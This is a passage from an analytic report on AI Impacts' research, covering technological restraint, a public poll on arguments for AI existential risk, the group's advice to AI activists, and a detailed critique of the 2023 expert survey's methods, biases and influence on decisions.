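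Korzekwa drew three main lessons from Heninger's research. First, social norms can be a powerful restraint, especially when they back up regulations. Second, scientists have unusual influence early on. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. Third, limiting the use of a technology can also stop it from improving. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper as countries built more of them, until regulation and public opposition slowed construction from about 1970 and the industry lost much of its chance to learn.

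His biggest doubt was whether the makers could have captured the value. A vaccine that arrives a month earlier may save many thousands of lives without earning its maker much more money, so the maker may never have been very tempted. AI companies can probably capture more of the value they create. AI is also past the early stage at which a taboo among scientists works best, and inspectors may struggle to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine. If a single system can endanger the world, even restraint as strong as that on nuclear power wouldn't be enough.

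The project also looked only for cases where restraint succeeded, so its findings can't be used to estimate how often restraint succeeds. Successful restraint is not necessarily wise, and Korzekwa himself thought public support for current nuclear safety rules was "gravely mistaken".

### Ten arguments and 500 readers

The reference pages that Grace had planned in 2022 appeared in August 2024 as AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which she wrote with Nathan Young. Each entry breaks an argument into numbered steps, gives a few counterarguments and usually names people who have spoken favorably of the argument. One of the ten entries is the three-part case from her essay, and its counterarguments include the comparison to corporations. The arguments overlap, so readers can't treat them as ten separate pieces of evidence.

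Grace and Young also wanted to know whether the arguments they found weakest would fail to persuade other people. They polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one, and Grace reported the results in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. An eleventh argument, used as a control, had the same introduction but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

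| Argument | Main idea | Effect on estimates of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI gives some people the power to create futures that others would find catastrophic | Among the largest increases |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up and spreads other dangerous technologies | Among the largest increases |
| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to make real choices | Among the largest increases |
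| Second species | AI comes to dominate humans as humans came to dominate other animals | Middle |
| Competent non-aligned agents | Capable AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human welfare | Middle |
| Loss of control via inferiority | People hand most decisions to AI because it makes them better | Middle |
| Powerful black boxes | Developers don't understand how their systems work | Near the bottom |
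| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition that leaves everyone worse off | Near the bottom |
| Large impacts | Very large changes tend to bring large risks | Near the bottom |
| Expert opinion | Experts see a substantial chance of extinction | Worst |

The effects were small. In the main round, the average estimate rose by about 1.3%, with 20% of participants raising their estimates, 15% lowering them and 65% leaving them unchanged. If everyone who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap that large between the two groups would appear about one time in fifteen. The ranking of the arguments is even less reliable, because an even split would put only about 45 people on each argument. Even before reading anything, participants gave lower estimates if they answered with buttons rather than a slider or a text box.

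The control argument did about as well as the real ones. It ranked third from the bottom at raising participants' estimates but third from the top for how compelling they found it, though they may only have meant that it was a good argument about music. The argument from expert opinion probably did worst because, as a commenter pointed out, it gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates. The participants' own median was 11%, so many of them had reason to lower their estimates.

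In the first round, which showed counterarguments under each argument, 21 of 40 participants lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The first-round result is the most awkward one for AI Impacts because the wiki prints counterarguments under every argument, as a neutral reference work should. If the result holds up, the layout may influence readers more than the reasoning does. Grace called the poll "small and scrappy", and its participants were members of the public rather than the group's intended readers.

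### Advice from environmentalism

In May 2024 Heninger published four posts on how environmentalism became a partisan issue in the United States. He argued in AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* that this was not inevitable. A 2021 survey of 17 advanced economies found no significant partisan gap in seven, while the American gap was almost twice as large as any other. In 1990 more than 70% of both Republicans and Democrats wanted more government spending on the environment. Republican support fell sharply over the next two decades.

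Partisanship doesn't seem to have helped the environmental movement. In AI Impacts' *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?*, Heninger counted major environmental laws since 1945 and found that Congress passed far more from the 1960s through the 1980s than before or since. Congress may have slowed down because it had already built the basic legal framework by 1990, so Heninger counted major amendments as well as new laws. The decline could also reflect a general rise in partisanship that made every kind of law harder to pass.

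AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* applies that history to AI safety, a movement Heninger thought was about where environmentalism had been in the 1960s. He mainly advised activists to make allies in both parties and not to give up on one side once a divide appears. He also warned against proposing badly designed laws, which give opponents something to rally against, and against taking positions on unrelated issues. He thought activists should be honest about their uncertainty even when exaggeration might persuade more people. Heninger acknowledged that this post contained more of his own opinions than the others and that one movement's history is limited evidence.

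### How far this was a break

The topics changed more than the underlying questions. The group's December 2020 list of key questions already put the type and degree of AI risk first, and it included how present-day actions affect the long term. Grace's list of ways to slow AI drew on her earlier study of Leo Szilard's attempts to keep nuclear research secret. The restraint project, like the study of technological jumps, used the history of other technologies as evidence about AI. The older work also continued. The blog covered a new expert survey in 2022, and it published a scoring of the 2016 survey's forecasts in 2023 and a reanalysis of the 2023 survey in 2024.

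A study of hardware prices helps readers guess what will happen, but some of the new work addressed how people should respond. Grace's slowdown essay argued for taking slowing AI seriously as an option, and Heninger told activists what to do, which is close to what Grace had called intervening.

The group explained individual projects but seems to have given no general reason for the change. Grace wrote about slowdown because she thought people had dismissed it too quickly. She had been discussing it for months when her essay came out, three weeks after ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have started her thinking, though it may have encouraged later posts on public opinion and regulation. New staff are another likely explanation, since the team grew quickly in 2022 and Heninger alone did the three restraint cases and the environmentalism series. The explanations involving ChatGPT and new staff are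 both inferences.

### The slowdown debate in 2026

By 2026 slowdown was no longer a neglected idea. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Signatories include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them.

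The signatories asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown, though some went further in personal comments. They accepted that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, but treated this as a reason to coordinate rather than to race. Grace had made a similar argument in a 2022 essay, but the text of the statement doesn't mention AI Impacts, and the similarity isn't evidence that the essay influenced anyone who signed.

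Coordination remains the main difficulty in slowing AI development. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (September 2026) cited an expert who thought getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

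## Whether the evidence is neutral and whether it changes decisions

AI Impacts' staff have published opinions about how fast AI should develop, but the group still wants readers to trust its research. In her 2022 message to applicants, Grace said the aim was "to establish whether or not there is AI risk", not to find the best way of convincing people of it.

Neutrality can mean several things. Neutrality in method means the researchers would have reached the same answer even if they had hoped for a different one. Neutrality in the choice of questions means the topics don't favor one view of AI from the start. Neutrality on policy means taking no side on what anyone should do.

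### What the slowdown essays cost

The staff gave up neutrality on policy when Grace tentatively favored slowing AI and Heninger advised activists on the group's blog. They wrote as individuals, but the group has three people and only one researcher, so readers can hardly separate the group's views from that researcher's.

AI Impacts has never been very neutral in choosing its questions. It puts the highest stakes first, so it spends more time on extinction than on, say, biased hiring software. Anyone who chooses questions by importance has to judge what is important, but readers who find extinction far-fetched will get little help with their own questions.

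It is harder to tell whether the essays also made the research methods less neutral. Someone who has publicly favored slowing AI has a reason to prefer findings that make AI look dangerous. That preference could affect many small research choices, such as which cases to include and when to stop checking. With one researcher left, no colleague with a different opinion can object. Skeptics may discount even sound work, and evidence that persuades only people who already agree will change few decisions.

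However, researchers have opinions whether or not they publish them, and publishing them tells readers which mistakes to look for. Grace had also described the blog as the place for "more opinionated takes", separate from the research pages, whose reasoning a non-expert should be able to check. This defense is stronger where the group publishes its data and procedure than where a result depends on the researchers' judgment, as some of the counts of technological jumps do.

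The ESPAI is the best test of method, because the group has described its procedure in detail and critics have gone looking for flaws.

### How the 2023 survey worked

In October 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could contact who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. It got answers from 2,778, a response rate of 15%. Most respondents could collect $50, and the team sent an announcement beforehand and many reminders afterwards. In the invitation, the team described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. It had also asked test respondents to think aloud as they answered, to find out how they understood the questions.

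To keep the survey short, the team put most questions to only a random portion of respondents. It also gave random groups different wordings of the same question. For timelines, half the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the probability of it happening within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The analysts fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

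Grace and colleagues reported a 50% chance by 2047 that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2022 survey had put the date at 2060. When the team asked about automating every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, the date was 2116. Answers to the first question also depended on its wording. Respondents given fixed probabilities put the milestone 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away. These two sets of answers could lead a philanthropist choosing between scholarships and salaries to opposite decisions. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it a very large survey "full of contradictions", which is fair, though the team found many of them because it was looking for them.

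The answers about catastrophe were more consistent. Every respondent was meant to get the first question below and one of the other three.

| Outcome | Median probability | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
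| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The third row is odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. But the answers differ less than the medians do. People tend to answer in round numbers, so when the share giving at least 10% rises from 47% to 51%, the median jumps from 5% to 10%.

These results are also some evidence that Grace's opinions did not affect the survey. Her slowdown essay came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and if it had led her to bias the second, the reported danger should have gone up. The average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the median stayed at 5%, where it had been since 2016. The team also had little room to bias the older questions because it kept almost all of them identical, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023)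 explains.

The team also published results that don't support slowing AI progress. When asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% of respondents chose slower progress and 39% chose faster. And 55% thought people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. But 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority.

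Other people can check the analysis because the team released the anonymized data. Adamczewski (2024) reanalyzed the 2023 forecasts in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, and *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduced his code, which anyone can use. AI Impacts published his report, so it isn't an independent audit, but skeptics could use the data and code to do their own.

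### Did worried researchers answer more often?

The team invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take the survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and argued that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens to cause it.

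Dietterich's complaint is about both framing and the choice of questions. On framing, Grace (2025) replied in *FAQ* that half the respondents answered a question about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. That reduces the effect of framing on the answers, but Dietterich is still right about the choice of questions, because a survey that asks everyone about extinction twice will produce headlines about extinction.

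The other problem is non-response bias, since people who share his view may also have declined. Grace had several replies:

- About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have left in protest partway through. Her case is weaker for 2022, when only 73% finished.
- About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.
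- Only 10% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, so AI safety researchers can't have made up much of the sample.
- Among respondents who had thought about those impacts only "a little" or "very little", the median for extinction or similar was also 5%.

The last reply is the best, because people who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to take a survey out of worry about it. But it answers one objection by relying on the people whose estimates are probably the least informed.

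A fairly small difference in response rates could have changed the 2023 result. In that survey, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If the true share among everyone invited was only 50%, the median would be on the verge of dropping below 5%. The survey would still have shown 58% if 17.4% of the more worried researchers had responded and 12.6% of the rest. Readers therefore shouldn't rely heavily on the exact figure of 5%.

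Outright refusal on Dietterich's grounds probably matters less. A tiny informal poll suggested to Grace that opinions might explain 10% of non-responses, though she thought this unlikely. If everyone in that 10% would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the 58% would fall only to about 53%.

Roughly 1,570 researchers with recent papers at leading venues gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. That finding holds however biased the sample is. Even if every non-respondent thought the chance was zero, these researchers would make up about 8% of those invited. Grace's first reason for running such surveys is that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and the data are good enough to show that this assumption is wrong.

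The team also compared respondents with non-respondents. Women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as researchers in general and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond. This group expected human-level AI sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the results more alarming.

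### Did the funders get what they paid for?

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 survey, and both fund much other work on AI risk. Grace thought it was reasonable in general to suspect bias in the funders' favor, but unlikely in this case. She said money for this kind of work had been easy to find, so she had little reason to please anyone. She also thought it would be strange to spend around $100,000 paying respondents to reduce bias and then introduce bias for the funders' sake.

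Her first point may be true of the survey, but it fits poorly with the group's shortage of money in 2023. Her second point is more convincing, because the payments, the wide invitation list and the fixed questions make the results harder to influence.

Funders also have a less direct influence, which she doesn't address in her replies. They decide which researchers can afford to run a survey of this size, and they have mostly chosen people who already took AI risk seriously. This affects the questions asked more than the answers. Grace and colleagues also thanked Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy's Alexander Berger, among dozens of other people, for help. They didn't say what the help was, and a sentence explaining it would have been useful.

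### Do the percentages mean anything?

Another objection is that people say 5% when they mean something far smaller. In a 2023 study, Karger and colleagues gave some college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". These participants put existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower than others had.

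Grace replied that someone who means 0.0001% and feels they must type a whole number would choose 0 or 1. She also noted that many respondents gave more than 10%, and that those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers than the rest. This largely answers the concern that respondents typed numbers they didn't mean. It doesn't rule out that people have no stable number in mind and let the answer format influence them, which AI Impacts' own poll of Americans also gave some reason to suspect. But Grace pointed out that she knew of only one study with so extreme an effect, and nobody has shown that the lower answers are more accurate.

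A broader criticism is that AI researchers can't forecast AI at all. Grace conceded much of this, acknowledging that respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be wrong, and that their answers change with the wording. She defended surveying them by arguing that every AI policy already depends on somebody's guess about the future, and that the guesses of thousands of well-informed people are better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. She thought readers should often respond with more dedicated analysis rather than act on the exact numbers, which is sensible but adds another stage of research before any decision.

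She named two other weaknesses. Non-response bias is hard to eliminate, and she suggested estimating what remains by paying some people much more than $50 to respond. It is unclear which catastrophes respondents had in mind, since "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" includes futures in which people survive without any control, and some respondents wrote in other disasters. The survey therefore doesn't support shortening the result to "a 5% chance of extinction".

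### Other surveys of researchers

Grace's *FAQ* says that the median has always been at least 5%, which is true of her own surveys. A 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues found a median of 2% for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". That survey drew on authors from two of the same conferences and had a response rate of about 20%, according to Grace and colleagues. Karger and colleagues asked only about extinction by 2100, and got medians of 3% from AI experts and 0.38% from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The narrower question may explain part of the gap. These results suggest that a typical AI researcher puts the risk at a few percent, but they leave real doubt about whether it is 2% or 10%.

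The largest later survey is by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) at University College London. They heard from more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries and asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team answers that the survey "suggests not".

This conflicts with the ESPAI less than it seems to, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation. The ESPAI respondents had similar priorities when they rated eleven scenarios. Of those respondents, 86% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh.

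Grace considered her own method better in most relevant ways. O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%, chose their survey population in a way she found opaque, and apparently excluded a fifth of completed surveys. Grace has a stake in the comparison, but a low response rate does weaken both surveys, and 4% is a greater weakness than her 15%. The London team also had a message. According to Tech Brew (2025), it wrote that researchers' varied views were being "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

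More recently, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe risks. In 2023 the median ESPAI respondent gave about even odds that such automation would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Concern may have grown since then, but the interviews can't show how much because the 25 researchers weren't a random sample.

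The 2024 round of the ESPAI should have filled some of this gap. In July 2025, Grace wrote in a comment on the EA Forum post *AI researcher surveys with similar results to Katja Grace* that the results "should be out soon", and three months later she was still promising them. They don't seem to have appeared since. When critics asked why she hadn't waited for a journal to publish the 2023 results, she replied that survey results are much more interesting sooner than later, and by that standard the 2024 results have already lost much of their value.

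### From attention to decisions

The ESPAI has attracted attention. The paper on the 2016 survey was among the most discussed of 2017, and critics have attacked the 2023 survey in large magazines. TIME put Grace on its 2024 list of influential people in AI, where Pillay (2024) credited her with giving readers some sense of how AI researchers think about the future. This attention fits the group's hope of channeling public interest productively, but its theory of change requires more than attention.

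Researchers also cite the work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, lists the 2023 survey among its references. It also lists the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions experts repeatedly, so there is now another source of expert opinion. A citation shows that an author found the survey relevant, but not that the author would have reached a different conclusion without it.

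Some of AI Impacts' influence may have come through its former staff rather than its publications. Tegan McCaslin, who worked on animal intelligence at AI Impacts, later helped write the forecasting study by Karger and colleagues. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the study of technological jumps, went on to lead the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI. In July 2026 that organization proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. AI Impacts can claim some credit for training forecasters, but Kokotajlo also worked at OpenAI in between, and nobody can say how much his work at AI Impacts contributed to the proposal.

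Showing that the research changed a decision requires naming who made it, which finding influenced them, and what they would have done otherwise. Grace's accounts of her work don't document such a case. Holden Karnofsky's request for help shows demand for the research but doesn't show that he acted on it. Grace's *FAQ* describes the survey as correcting a mistaken belief that AI researchers aren't worried, but doesn't identify a funder or government that changed a decision as a result.

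The group's grants don't show whether its research changes decisions either. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded it repeatedly, so they presumably found the work valuable, though a two-year gap in the second fund's support suggests a more mixed view. But a funder can value research because it improves public debate, or because the funder trusts the researchers, without ever using a finding to choose between two grants. Conversely, a funder may drop a plan after reading one of the group's pages and never tell anyone why.
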